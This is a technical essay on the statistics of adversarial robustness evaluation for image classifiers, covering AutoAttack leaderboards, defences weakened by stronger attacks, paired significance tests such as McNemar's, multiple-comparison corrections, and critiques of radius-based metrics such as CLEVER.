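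In practice, the attack's randomness can add very little variance. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack, their leaderboard's standard suite, with four random seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviations across seeds were between 0.000 and 0.018 percentage points. For a CIFAR-10 network that scored 62.82%, the standard deviation was 0.016 points across seeds, compared with the 0.48 points expected from drawing new test images. Runs with different seeds use the same search methods and may miss adversarial examples for the same images, so a small spread across seeds is not evidence of a small attack gap.

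### Two columns on a leaderboard

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each only on the images for which all previous attacks failed. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. The leaderboard excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, make random choices or run an optimisation loop for each input, because standard attacks are unreliable against them. A second column lists the best known accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy found by AutoAttack or any other evaluation.

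In 2021, the two columns nearly agreed for the three leading CIFAR-10 networks:

| Rank | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 66.58% | 66.56% | 0.02 |
| 2 | 65.88% | 65.87% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 64.64% | 64.58% | 0.06 |

The largest difference is six images out of 10,000, while the Hoeffding half-width is equivalent to 136 images. The agreement is also unlikely to be due to chance in this test set. If the extra evaluation breaks six more images in 10,000, the exact one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its advantage in the whole population is 0.12 percentage points.

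The best known accuracy is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so these differences show only the part of AutoAttack's gap found so far. There are reasons to think the rest is small for these networks. Their developers used adversarial training, which means training on attacked images. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found no sign that the original form of this method obstructs gradients. Many researchers have since attacked the standard adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Croce and colleagues report that its accuracies under the three strongest attacks differ by only 0.07 points, but they warn that some attacks may now be overfitted to it.

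### Defences that collapsed

Other defences lost most of their reported accuracy under stronger attacks. Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences accepted at one machine learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on obstructed gradients. Their attacks reduced six of these to between 0% and 9% accuracy, and the seventh to 55%. Two years later, Croce and Hein tested over 50 published models. For all but one, accuracy under AutoAttack, or a version of it that needs slightly more computation, was lower than the original papers had reported. AutoAttack itself lowered the accuracy of 13 models by more than 10 points.

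By then, most developers of defences were testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they examined. The table gives four of their CIFAR-10 results, at the budgets they used.

| Defence | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy under stronger attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k-winners-take-all, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
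| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |

At first, attacking the ensemble more effectively required no new technique. Tripling PGD's step size reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 48.4% to 26%, and raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 and then 250 reduced it to 20% and 10%. If the original accuracy was measured on 10,000 images, its 95% Hoeffding interval ran from 47.0% to 49.8%. That interval may well have contained A, but it was almost 50 points above R.

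Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they attacked, but they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their attacks' success rate doesn't estimate how often published defences fail in general. Croce and Hein's larger collection is a better guide to how common large gaps were at the time.

AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate robust accuracy. Under AutoAttack, a k-winners-take-all network with a reported accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.50%, and Croce and colleagues reduced this to 7.40% just by restarting Square Attack 30 times. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) describes a program that assembles an attack for each defence from known components. On 10 of 24 defences, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack. Tramèr and colleagues had argued that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. The program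 shows that they can be partly automated, but a person might still find a stronger attack.

### Detecting an unreliable result

Some large gaps can be detected without a stronger attack, because the measured accuracies violate a relation that must hold for robust accuracy. Athalye and colleagues list several such warning signs. Robust accuracy can't rise when the budget grows, so an attack that succeeds less often with a larger budget must be missing some errors. Other warning signs are random sampling that finds errors where a gradient attack finds none, and an attack without access to the network's internals that beats one with full access.

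The error-correcting defence in the table had failed such a check in its own paper, which reported nearly 40% accuracy when every colour value could change by half its range. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and a deterministic classifier can give that grey image only one label. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy is then at most 10%, so the reported figure was too high by at least about 30 points. The defence's developers had cited the same accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking.

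AutoAttack includes an automatic check of this kind. It prints a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. In 2021, the k-winners-take-all network was the only leaderboard entry with this warning.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) blame misleading attack results on unverified code and unequal computing budgets, and rank existing implementations under standard conditions. The ranking helps an evaluator choose a strong attack, but doesn't bound how often that attack misses adversarial examples that exist.

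In *AUTO-ART*, Talluri (2026) proposes a quick screening test for gradient masking and reports a 92% detection rate. The evidence for this figure is weak. The test detected 11 of 12 set-ups already known to mask gradients, but Talluri chose the main signal's threshold to reach that rate on the same 12. Even if the 12 had been new cases, the exact 95% interval would run from 62% to nearly 100%. The main signal is the average length of the loss gradient, with values *above* 0.1 counting as a warning, so it would miss the vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein described. On ten leaderboard networks, the test flagged the two with the lowest accuracy under attack, but Talluri doesn't show that a stronger attack lowers their accuracy further.

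Talluri's literature review suggests that the underlying problem persists. It cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some settings, which is a reason not to assume that every adversarially trained network has a small gap. It also cites a finding from the same year that defences which clean images with a diffusion model collapse once the attacker computes gradients correctly.

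### Bracketing robust accuracy

Passing every check doesn't bound the gap, but proofs of robustness, called certificates, can. Let Ĉ be the certified accuracy measured on the test images. Then Ĉ ≤ R_n ≤ Â on any test set. Widening each end by a one-sided half-width at confidence 1 − δ/2 gives

Ĉ − t ≤ R ≤ Â + t, where t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

and both limits hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. If the proofs themselves hold only with a stated confidence, as for some methods, part of δ must cover their possible failure.

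Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, 6,000 are still classified correctly under attack and 4,500 have certificates. At 95% confidence, t is 1.36 points, so robust accuracy is between 43.6% and 61.4%. Of the 17.7 points in this range, 15 come from the 1,500 images that are classified correctly under attack but have no certificate. With a million images and the same proportions, the range would still be 15.3 points wide. To narrow it much further, the evaluator needs a stronger attack or a better certificate.

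Croce and colleagues leave certificates off their leaderboard because these lower bounds often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks trained without certification in mind. That is sensible for ranking networks, but it means the leaderboard gives no lower bound on any network's robust accuracy. Such a bound is also valid only if the software that computes it is correct, and Talluri cites a benchmark that revealed bugs in three network verifiers.

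### Which error dominates

The two-sided Hoeffding half-width equals an attack gap g when n = ln(2/δ)/(2g²). At 95% confidence, shrinking the half-width to 0.06 percentage points, the largest difference between the two leaderboard columns, takes about 5.1 million images, while shrinking it to 10 points takes 185. Sampling error is therefore probably larger than the attack gap for deterministic, adversarially trained networks on which several dissimilar attacks agree. For a new defence that only its developers have attacked, the attack gap is the larger concern on any test set of normal size.

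This affects how an evaluator should use computing time, which is often scarce. AutoAttack took almost 12 hours on one graphics processor for a single CIFAR-10 network. For the ensemble in the table, 50 PGD steps left 20% accuracy and 250 steps left 10%. Attacking 10,000 images with 50 steps each takes as many steps as attacking 2,000 images with 250 each. If the same accuracies held on both sets, the one-sided 95% upper limit on robust accuracy would be 21.2% with 10,000 images and 12.7% with 2,000.

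## When is a difference in robustness between two classifiers real?

In 2021, the two leading CIFAR-10 networks on the public leaderboard had best known accuracies of 66.56% and 65.87% under attack. The gap of 0.69 points is 69 images out of 10,000. If the two scores were independent, their variances would add, giving the difference a standard deviation of 0.67 points. Two equally robust networks would then differ by at least 0.69 points about 30% of the time.

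However, the scores are not independent, because both networks were tested on the same images. If a test set contains many blurry photographs, both scores fall and the gap hardly changes. A comparison should therefore use the per-image differences instead of the two totals.

### Counting disagreements

Let D_i be 1 if only the first network withstands the attack on image i, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both do or neither does. The average of the D_i over the test set is the measured gap. If b is the population share of images on which only the first network is right, and c the share on which only the second is, the true gap is Δ = b − c. Since D_i² is 1 when exactly one network is right and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the disagreement share d = b + c. The variance of one difference is therefore d − Δ², and the standard error (the standard deviation of the measured gap) is

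SE = √( (d − Δ²) / n ).

If the leading networks disagree on 5% of images, the standard error is 0.22 points, and the gap is 3.1 standard errors. If their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 45% of images, and the standard error would be the 0.67 points calculated above.

This gap is too small to detect by applying Hoeffding's inequality to all 10,000 differences. The differences lie between −1 and 1, which doubles the 95% half-width from 1.36 to 2.72 points. The inequality allows for a variance of 1, as if the networks disagreed on every image, but the actual variance is about 0.05.

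McNemar's test uses only the disagreements. If two networks are equally accurate, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either, so the number that favour the first behaves like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses. With 5% disagreement, the counts for the leading networks would be as follows.

| | Second network right | Second network wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First network right | 6,371 | 285 |
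| First network wrong | 216 | 3,128 |

The test statistic is the difference between the two disagreement counts divided by the square root of their sum, here 69/√501 = 3.1. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.2% of the time. An evaluator can also use the binomial distribution to calculate this probability exactly at any sample size.

Hoeffding's inequality does show the gap when applied to the 501 disagreements alone. The first network does better on 56.9% of them, and the interval has a half-width of 6.1 points, so its lower end is just above 50%.

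### A significant gap can still come from the attack

McNemar's test compares accuracies under attack. The difference it measures is the difference in robust accuracy plus the difference in how often the attack fails to find an existing adversarial example, so it equals the difference in robust accuracy only if the attack fails equally often on both networks. For the two leading networks, further attacks changed the measured difference only from 0.70 to 0.69 points. Comparisons involving new defences are riskier, and Talluri lists new attacks reversing leaderboard rankings as one of five contradictions in the literature.

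*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposed DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model before classification. Under attack on 512 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure scored 70.64%, 5.4 points more than the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. This gap would pass McNemar's test at the 95% level even if the two systems disagreed on 39% of the images. But, as noted earlier, the accuracy of defences of this kind falls sharply when the attack computes gradients correctly. The gap therefore probably reflects a real difference in accuracy under that attack, but probably not in robust accuracy.

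### How often do robust networks disagree?

The 5% in the example is an assumption. Leaderboard scores alone don't give the disagreement share, but anyone can measure it by attacking two published networks and counting the disagreements.

Attacking DiffPure took so much computation that Nie and colleagues used a fixed random subset of 512 test images, and they rescored the leaderboard's networks on the same subset. For eleven networks tested at the L∞ budget of 8/255, the subset scores differed from the full-test scores by between −0.10 and +3.01 points. The expected standard error is about 2.1 points, so shifts of this size are unremarkable. Ten of the eleven shifts were upward, probably because the shared subset was a little easier than average for all the networks. So many upward shifts would be surprising if each network had been scored on a separate sample.

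A shift that all networks share cancels out when they are compared. The remaining variation between their shifts has a standard deviation of 1.07 points and comes from images on which the networks disagree. Solving the standard error formula for the disagreement rate gives an average of about 13%. The same calculation for ten networks tested at the L2 budget of 0.5 gives about 11%. With so few networks, the true averages could easily be half or twice as large, and two networks built in similar ways may disagree less than the average pair. If the two leaders disagree on 13% of images, the gap between them would be 1.9 standard errors, just short of significance at the 95% level.

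Nie and colleagues state that the relative performance of the networks was the same on the subset as on the full test set. This is nearly right, since only four of the 100 pairs of networks in the two lists are in the opposite order on the subset, and the networks in each of those pairs were less than a point apart on the full test set. The standard error of a gap on 512 images is about 1.5 points, so reversals between networks this close are expected.

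### Neighbours on a leaderboard

*GREAT Score* (Li, Chen and Ho, 2023), which proposes a different robustness metric, includes a later snapshot of the leaderboard. It lists 17 CIFAR-10 networks at the L2 budget of 0.5, with accuracies under attack from 82.32% down to 66.09%. The fourth and fifth networks scored 78.80% and 78.79%, a difference of one image, which no test could distinguish from chance. The largest gap between consecutive networks in the ranking was 3.67 percentage points.

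The table shows how many of the 16 gaps between neighbours are significant at the 95% level under each method. The paired rows assume 11% disagreement for every pair.

| Method | Gap needed, in points | Significant gaps out of 16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoeffding on all differences | 2.7 | 1 |
| Scores treated as independent | 1.1 to 1.3 | 6 |
| Paired comparison | 0.65 | 10 |
| Paired, corrected for 136 comparisons | 1.18 | 7 |

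The last row allows for the number of possible comparisons. Seventeen networks form 136 pairs, and if all the networks were equally robust, about seven pairs would still differ significantly by chance at the 95% level. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error probability by the number of comparisons, which raises the threshold from 1.96 to about 3.56 standard errors. Dividing by 16, the number of neighbouring pairs in the ranking, would not be enough, because the scores determine which networks are neighbours. A comparison that an evaluator chose before seeing any scores needs no correction.

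Two classifiers that differ significantly at one budget may rank differently at another. Li and colleagues ranked networks by their robustness to attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at L2 budgets of 0.3 and 0.7. The rank correlation between the two budgets was 0.9485, where 1 means identical rankings. Both rankings used the same images, so at least part of the difference probably reflects different population values and would remain with a larger test set.

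### Many models on one test set

A guarantee for a whole leaderboard must cover every score at once. As with the fifteen corruptions earlier, this means dividing δ equally among the scores, a step known as the union bound. For M models, Hoeffding's half-width becomes

t = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this is 1.36 points for one model and 2.06 points for 120.

Selecting the best score also introduces a bias, since the top model was probably lucky. Suppose 120 models are equally robust, with a true accuracy of 65% under attack, and any two disagree on 12% of images. The highest measured score would then exceed 65% by about 0.6 points on average. If the models' errors were independent, the excess would be about 1.2 points, because the models would disagree on more images. The 2.06-point half-width already allows for this bias, just as the wider interval did for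 the worst of the fifteen corruptions.

The same bias affects a team that trains ten versions of a network, reports the one with the best test score and compares it with a rival's single network. McNemar's test will favour the team's network too often, because the test assumes the team chose its network before testing.

### Designing models after seeing the scores

The union bound also assumes that the 120 models existed before anyone saw a test score. In practice, researchers study the leaderboard and then design new models. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can inflate scores much more than choosing among existing models.

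If 120 classifiers guess at random on a test set of 10,000 images with two equally common classes, each scores close to 50%. If a researcher then reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50% and combines all 120 by majority vote, the combination scores about 53.5% on the same test set, although it is right only half the time on new images. For k random classifiers and n images, the excess over 50% is roughly √(k/n)/π. The 2.06-point half-width doesn't cover this 3.5-point excess because the researcher needed the test scores to build the combined classifier.

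A valid bound would have to cover every model that the researcher might have submitted. Each score on n images has n + 1 possible values, so k earlier scores can lead to at most (n + 1)^k different next models. A union bound over all of them gives a half-width of about 23 points for the 120th model, which is too wide to be useful for ranking. If researchers learned from the leaderboard only whether each submission beat the record, there would be at most 2^k possible next models, and the half-width would fall to 6.6 points. Both bounds assume that researchers learn nothing else about the test images, but CIFAR-10's test images are public.

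Results in practice have been much better than this worst case. Recht and colleagues built new test sets and found little sign that years of tuning had inflated scores on the old ones. This may be partly because models agree on many images, which leaves fewer on which tuning can favour one model over another. But the study measured ordinary accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about leaderboards for accuracy under attack.

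The safest solution is to compare the final models on images that nobody used to design or select them. A team without new images could split CIFAR-10's test set, using 5,000 images to choose a model and the other 5,000 to report its score. Halving the number of images used for reporting increases the standard error of a comparison by about 40%. The split protects against bias from the team's own model selection, but not from years of earlier work by others on the same images.

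### Small subsets and training runs

In *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) tested classifiers that combine predictions over many noisy copies of each image. This is slow, so their main CIFAR-10 comparison used only 200 test images. They also scored three methods without any attack, at four noise levels, first on 500 images and then on all 10,000.

In all twelve cases, accuracy was lower on the 200 images than on the full test set, by 1.8 to 6.6 points. The standard error with 200 images is about 3 points, so the largest difference is a little over two standard errors, which is high but plausible for the largest of twelve. If the twelve samples were independent, the differences would all have the same sign only about once in 2,000 times. But every method was tested on the same 200 images, which Lyu and colleagues note were harder than the rest.

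The small subset also changed some of the rankings. At the lowest noise level, the new method scored 78.5% on 200 images and a well-tuned version of the standard method scored 79.0%, but on 10,000 images the new method led by 83.4% to 82.7%. At the next noise level, tuning the standard method appeared to make no difference on 200 images (70.6% with tuning and 70.7% without), but it added 3.5 points on the full test set. If two methods disagree on 12% of images, the standard error of the gap between their scores on 200 images is about 2.4 points, so a subset this small can easily hide or reverse such differences.

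The error bars that Lyu and colleagues report don't include this uncertainty. They are standard deviations over three training runs with different random seeds. For the new method, which scored 78.5%, the standard deviation was 0.7 points. Its score on the full test set is higher by seven of these standard deviations. Retraining the network doesn't measure how much the score would vary with a different draw of images.

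Results can vary more between training runs than they do from sampling the test images. For the untuned standard method at the second noise level, the variation between runs was 2.6 points on the full test set, while drawing 10,000 images contributes only about 0.44 points. McNemar's test on one network from each method can therefore establish that one network is better than the other, but not that its training method is better, which requires several runs of each method.

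### Redrawn and altered test sets

Li and colleagues also tested how much a ranking changes with the test set. They drew 10,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images at random, ranked networks by accuracy under attack and compared this ranking with the one from all 50,000 images. Over 100 draws, the rank correlation was 0.907 ± 0.0256. They conclude that rankings vary notably when the test set is too small or unrepresentative.

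Random sampling probably can't explain this result. If the trial used the five ImageNet networks that the paper evaluates elsewhere, swapping two neighbours in the ranking gives a rank correlation of exactly 0.9. The reported mean and standard deviation then match 93 draws with one swap and 7 with none. But on the leaderboard, the closest two of these networks are 0.92 points apart, and random draws of 10,000 images should reverse them at most about 5% of the time. Even two nearly tied networks should swap in only about half the draws, because the order on the full test set is at least as likely as its reverse. A systematic difference between the two evaluations, such as different attack settings, seems a more likely cause than sampling error.

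Changing the type of image can also change how networks rank. Li and colleagues attacked the 17 CIFAR-10 networks on 500 artificial images from a generative model, and the rank correlation with the leaderboard was only 0.73. One network fell from second place to eleventh. Another, which had trailed it by 6.1 points on the leaderboard, led it by 3.0 points on the artificial images. That change of 9.1 points is about four standard errors even if we treat the scores as independent, so sampling alone can't plausibly explain it. The artificial images probably come from a noticeably different distribution, on which different networks do well.

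Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, argue that tiny changes to a test set can greatly change a robustness score. They describe a hypothetical classifier that is robust on 70% of one test set and only 40% of another, although both represent the same distribution. With 20 test examples in each set, this difference of 30 percentage points is about two standard errors, so it could occur by chance. With 154 examples in each set, the same difference is more than five standard errors.

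Their experiment used groups of decision trees, which classify inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. They checked the robustness of each test point with an exact method, so there was no attack gap. For each of three datasets, they made 100 new test sets by moving every original point slightly at random, and kept only cases in which accuracy stayed roughly the same. Robustness varied most on a diabetes dataset, from 63.0% to 70.1%.

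This range is smaller than sampling error would produce. The reported diabetes scores are all multiples of 1/154, which implies a test set of 154 examples and a standard error of about 3.8 percentage points. Across 100 independently drawn test sets of this size, the lowest and highest scores would typically differ by about 19 percentage points. Calzavara and colleagues found a range of 7 percentage points because every altered example stayed close to its original, so the experiment understates how much robustness would vary between new samples.

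Moving the points can also introduce a bias. On a dataset of RNA sequences, the standard model had a robustness of 68.6% on the original test set. For three of the four sizes of movement, none of the 100 altered sets had a higher score, and the lowest score fell from 67.6% to 65.0% as the movements grew. If the altered sets were equivalent to the original, the original would have the highest score only about 1% of the time. The movements probably pushed points towards places where the classifier is less robust.

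Calzavara and colleagues propose replacing robustness with "resilience", the share of test points that are robust and whose neighbouring points also keep a stable label under attack. Resilience is stricter, and the difference can be large. For one tree trained to resist attacks on a breast cancer dataset, robustness was 94.1%, while the proven lower bound on resilience was 79.3%. Resilience is still an average of zeros and ones over the same test points, so its error bar depends on n in the same way.

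## Is distance to the decision boundary a sound basis for a metric?

Robust accuracy measures whether a classifier withstands perturbations up to a fixed size on each input, but not by what margin. The radius of robustness, the distance from an input to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, measures that margin. Evaluators usually combine the radii into one score by taking their mean or minimum. Giraudon and colleagues argue that neither is reliable, and call the mean a "statistically weak measure".

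Their argument is geometric. Class regions share borders, so even a perfect classifier has some inputs very close to a boundary and others far from one. A test set with many inputs near a border gives a low mean radius, and one with many typical inputs gives a high mean radius, even for the same classifier. They propose that an ideal score should have three properties:

- *Monotony*: if two classifiers are equally accurate and all correctly classified inputs are farther from A's boundary than from B's, then A scores at least as high as B.
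- *Separability*: if every correctly classified input lies on the boundary, the score is zero.
- *Subset independence*: the score doesn't depend on which samples the evaluator uses.

They note that the mean and minimum radius satisfy monotony and separability but not subset independence.

### Independence from the sample

Taken literally, subset independence requires an estimator with zero variance. A score that is the same on every subset is the same on every input, so one image would be enough to measure it. Accuracy and any other average of a quantity that differs between inputs fail this requirement. The mean radius could meet it only if all radii were equal, and Giraudon and colleagues themselves say that equal radii are not necessarily desirable.

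A more reasonable requirement is that the score have the right expectation and a small, known variance. The mean of exactly measured radii is unbiased, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the radii divided by √n. If that standard deviation is half the mean, the standard error is 5% of the mean with 100 inputs and 0.5% with 10,000. Accuracy has the same kind of sampling error.

Giraudon and colleagues anticipate the reply that evaluators usually compare classifiers on the same images. They answer that this comparison is a weak test if the images are unusually easy or hard. That is a fair worry about a badly chosen test set, but it applies to accuracy too. With a random test set, a paired comparison works for radii as it does for accuracy.

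### The minimum and the mean

A more serious problem with the minimum radius is that its expectation depends on the size of the test set. One misclassified image makes it zero, so the leaderboard network, with 92.23% accuracy, would score above zero on only about 0.03% of test sets of 100 images.

Leaving out misclassified images does little to improve the minimum radius as a metric. If the remaining radii are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected minimum of n radii is 1/(n + 1), which is about 0.01 for 100 images and 0.0001 for 10,000. The sample minimum converges to the population minimum, which is zero for any classifier with inputs arbitrarily close to its boundary. A large minimum radius may therefore mean only that the test set was small.

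Giraudon and colleagues illustrate this with 300 CIFAR-10 images and random noise. With all 300 images, errors occurred at every noise level. After they removed the images with the highest losses, there was a range of noise levels with no errors.

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the mean radius only if radii have an upper limit, which they may lack. A radius is infinite if no allowed change to an image produces a mistake, and one infinite radius makes the mean infinite. Pixel values between 0 and 1 limit the L2 distance between two CIFAR-10 images to √3072, or about 55. Even if we cap all radii at this limit, the half-width of Hoeffding's 95% confidence interval for 10,000 images is 0.75, which is too wide to be useful because the radii of interest are mostly below 2.

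The evaluator can fix this by clipping, which means choosing a cap in advance and counting every larger radius as equal to the cap. With a cap of 1, the half-width falls to 0.0136. The clipped mean still has a clear meaning, since it is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε from 0 to the cap. Alternatively, the evaluator can use the empirical Bernstein bound, which doesn't require such a low cap. With a range of 55 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its half-width is about 0.07, a tenth of Hoeffding's.

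These half-widths do not cover errors in measuring the radii. An attack that finds a mistake at some distance proves only that the radius is no larger. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) ran two attacks on the same images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For one small network, the average L2 distance was 1.50 with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, and 4.44 with an attack designed for the L∞ norm. The average L∞ distance was 0.455 with the CW attack and 0.288 with the other. Taking the smaller distance for each image would improve the estimate but leave it biased upwards.

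### Dividing each radius by the log-odds

Giraudon and colleagues propose dividing each radius by a measure of how easy the input is. Their motivating case is logistic regression with two classes. Let s be the weighted sum β·x + β₀, with its sign chosen so that s is positive when the classifier is right. The model gives the correct class the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the cross-entropy loss is

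ℓ = −ln p = ln(1 + e^(−s)).

The function g(ℓ) = −ln(e^ℓ − 1) reverses this calculation and returns s, which is also the log-odds of the correct class, ln(p/(1 − p)). The decision boundary is the set of points where s = 0, and the distance from x to it is s/‖β‖. For every correctly classified input, therefore,

r / g(ℓ) = (s/‖β‖) / s = 1/‖β‖.

A misclassified input has r = 0 and adds nothing, so the average of these ratios over a test set is the measured accuracy divided by ‖β‖. The score therefore varies with the choice of samples, because measured accuracy does. At 90% accuracy with 100 images, its standard error is 3.3% of its value. Giraudon and colleagues describe the score as independent of the choice of samples in this case, but that is true only among correctly classified inputs.

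The score has low variance but no longer measures distance. Doubling β and β₀ leaves the boundary, the labels and all radii unchanged but halves the score. The score can therefore violate monotony. Suppose classifiers A and B label every test input correctly, and every input is 1 unit from A's boundary and 0.7 units from B's. If ‖β‖ is 2 for A and 1 for B, A scores 0.5 and B scores 1, although A is more robust on every input. Giraudon and colleagues say that monotony holds whatever the weighting, but this is guaranteed only if both classifiers use the same weights, and here the weights depend on each classifier's own losses.

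They justify 1/‖β‖ as the margin of a support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the distance to the nearest training points. But a support vector machine fixes the scale of β by setting s = 1 at those points, whereas logistic regression has no such rule. If a plane separates the training data perfectly, training without a penalty on large weights keeps increasing ‖β‖, so the score tends to zero even as the boundary settles.

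There is also a mismatch between the definition and the formula. Giraudon and colleagues define the score as the expected radius when inputs are drawn with probability proportional to 1/g(ℓ), but their formula is the plain mean of the ratios r/g(ℓ). A true expectation would divide by the sum of the weights:

Σ(rᵢ/gᵢ) / Σ(1/gᵢ).

In two-class logistic regression with no errors, the weighted expectation is the harmonic mean of the radii, which depends heavily on the smallest ones. If the input density is positive right up to the boundary, this mean tends to zero as n grows. The weighted expectation therefore behaves much like the minimum, and only the mean of ratios has the constant value they derive.

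With more than two classes, a classifier can be right near the boundary with p below 1/2. The ratio is then negative, so a larger radius lowers the mean of ratios. For example, if the classifier gives the correct class 40% and the others 35% and 25%, the log-odds are −0.41. If p is just above 1/2, the ratio can be very large. At p = 50.1%, the log-odds are 0.004, so an input with a radius of 1 contributes 250 to the sum, which raises the mean over a test set of 100 by 2.5.

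Such inputs can occur even in linear models. If there are K classes and the weight vectors of any two are a distance w apart, a correctly classified input with log-odds g has a radius between g/w and (g + ln(K − 1))/w. (The published proposition reverses these limits.) With ten classes, an input with log-odds of zero can have a radius of up to 2.2/w. If such inputs are not rare, the ratio has no finite expectation, and the score may not converge as the test set grows. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply because the ratios are unbounded. Fitting a line to the radii and log-odds would avoid the division, but the slope would still depend on the scale of the classifier's scores.

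### Tests of the difficulty-weighted score

Experiments by Giraudon and colleagues give the score some support. For 100 MNIST images and a ten-class logistic regression, a linear fit on g(ℓ) explained 93% of the variance in the radii. The relation was also roughly linear, apart from some outliers, for two neural networks, LeNet5 on MNIST and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10.

To test subset independence, they took 100 random images for each network and split them into the 50 with the lowest loss and the 50 with the highest. They report the difference between the two halves' scores divided by their sum, which can be used to calculate the ratio of the larger score to the smaller.

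| Network | Mean radius: relative difference (ratio) | Difficulty-weighted score: relative difference (ratio) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet5 | 0.38 (2.2) | 0.08 (1.2) |
| ResNet18 | 0.44 (2.6) | 0.12 (1.3) |

The weighted score clearly depends less on difficulty. But splitting by loss is a much harsher test than drawing a random sample, and it favours a score that divides by a function of the loss. The experiment doesn't show that the weighted score has a smaller sampling error, because that also depends on how much the ratios vary within each half.

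In another test, with 60 CIFAR-10 images, adversarial training raised the mean radius about threefold, from 2.4 to 7.1, and the weighted score about sixfold, from 0.25 to 1.49. Lower confidence could explain the larger rise in the weighted score, since halving the log-odds doubles that score at the same radius.

The radii that Giraudon and colleagues report are doubtful because they searched only random directions. At each distance, they tried at most 5,000 directions and halved the distance if any of them changed the label. In high dimensions, random directions are nearly parallel to the boundary, so they reach it only at a large distance. For a flat boundary, the best of 5,000 directions overestimates the radius by a factor of about 8 on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. This factor would cancel when comparing two linear classifiers, but not necessarily when comparing networks with curved boundaries.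 The experiments measure robustness to random noise more than distance to the nearest mistake.

### CLEVER: estimating a radius from slopes

Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for Network Robustness) estimates how close a mistake could be, without searching for one. For an input x, let m(x) be the classifier's score for its chosen class minus its score for some other class. The label can change to that other class only where m falls to zero. If m changes by at most L per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero at a distance less than m(x)/L from x, so m(x)/L is a lower bound on the distance to that change.

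L is the largest gradient norm of m in a ball of radius R around the input, and finding it exactly is impractical for large networks. Weng and colleagues draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball, with R = 5, and record the largest gradient norm in each batch. Extreme value theory describes the possible limiting distributions of such maxima, and the reverse Weibull distribution is a natural choice if the gradient norms are bounded, because it has a finite upper end. Weng and colleagues fit this distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as the estimate of L. The CLEVER score is m(x) divided by this estimate, capped at R. For an untargeted attack, it is the smallest such value over all other classes.

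The largest sampled gradient can only underestimate L and so overestimate the radius. The fitted distribution is meant to correct this by extrapolating. Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a standard test, which rejected it for almost none of the images. However, they had fitted the parameters to the same maxima, which makes the test too lenient. A good fit to the bulk of the data also gives little information about exactly where the distribution's upper end lies.

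In high dimensions, CLEVER's sampling also tends to miss the region near the image, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface. On CIFAR-10, the chance that even one of the 512,000 points lies within 4.95 of the image is about two in a hundred million, while the attacks in the same paper succeed at L2 distances of around 0.2. CLEVER therefore assumes that gradients far from the image resemble those near it.

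The CW attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input, so any CLEVER score above it is not a valid lower bound. The table shows some average L2 results for attacks that aim at a particular class.

| Network | Target class | CW attack distance | CLEVER score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, seven layers | Runner-up | 0.188 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | Runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
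| MNIST, bounded activations | Least likely | 2.349 | 3.312 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | Least likely | 0.628 | 0.524 |

In the second and third rows, even the average score is too high. For Inception-v3, the average does not look too high, but the score exceeded the attack distance on 25% of 100 images (exact 95% confidence interval 17% to 35%). The share of invalid scores may be larger, because the attack may have missed the nearest misclassified input. For the two other ImageNet networks, the score exceeded the attack distance on at most 4% of images. Weng and colleagues acknowledge the weaker result for Inception-v3 and note that the excess was usually small.

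Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objects that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function, which rounds each pixel to one of 255 levels, in front of an ordinary, vulnerable network. The rounding hardly changes the image, but its gradient is zero everywhere except at the steps, so random points almost never have a non-zero gradient. CLEVER therefore treats the network as constant and gives it the highest possible score.

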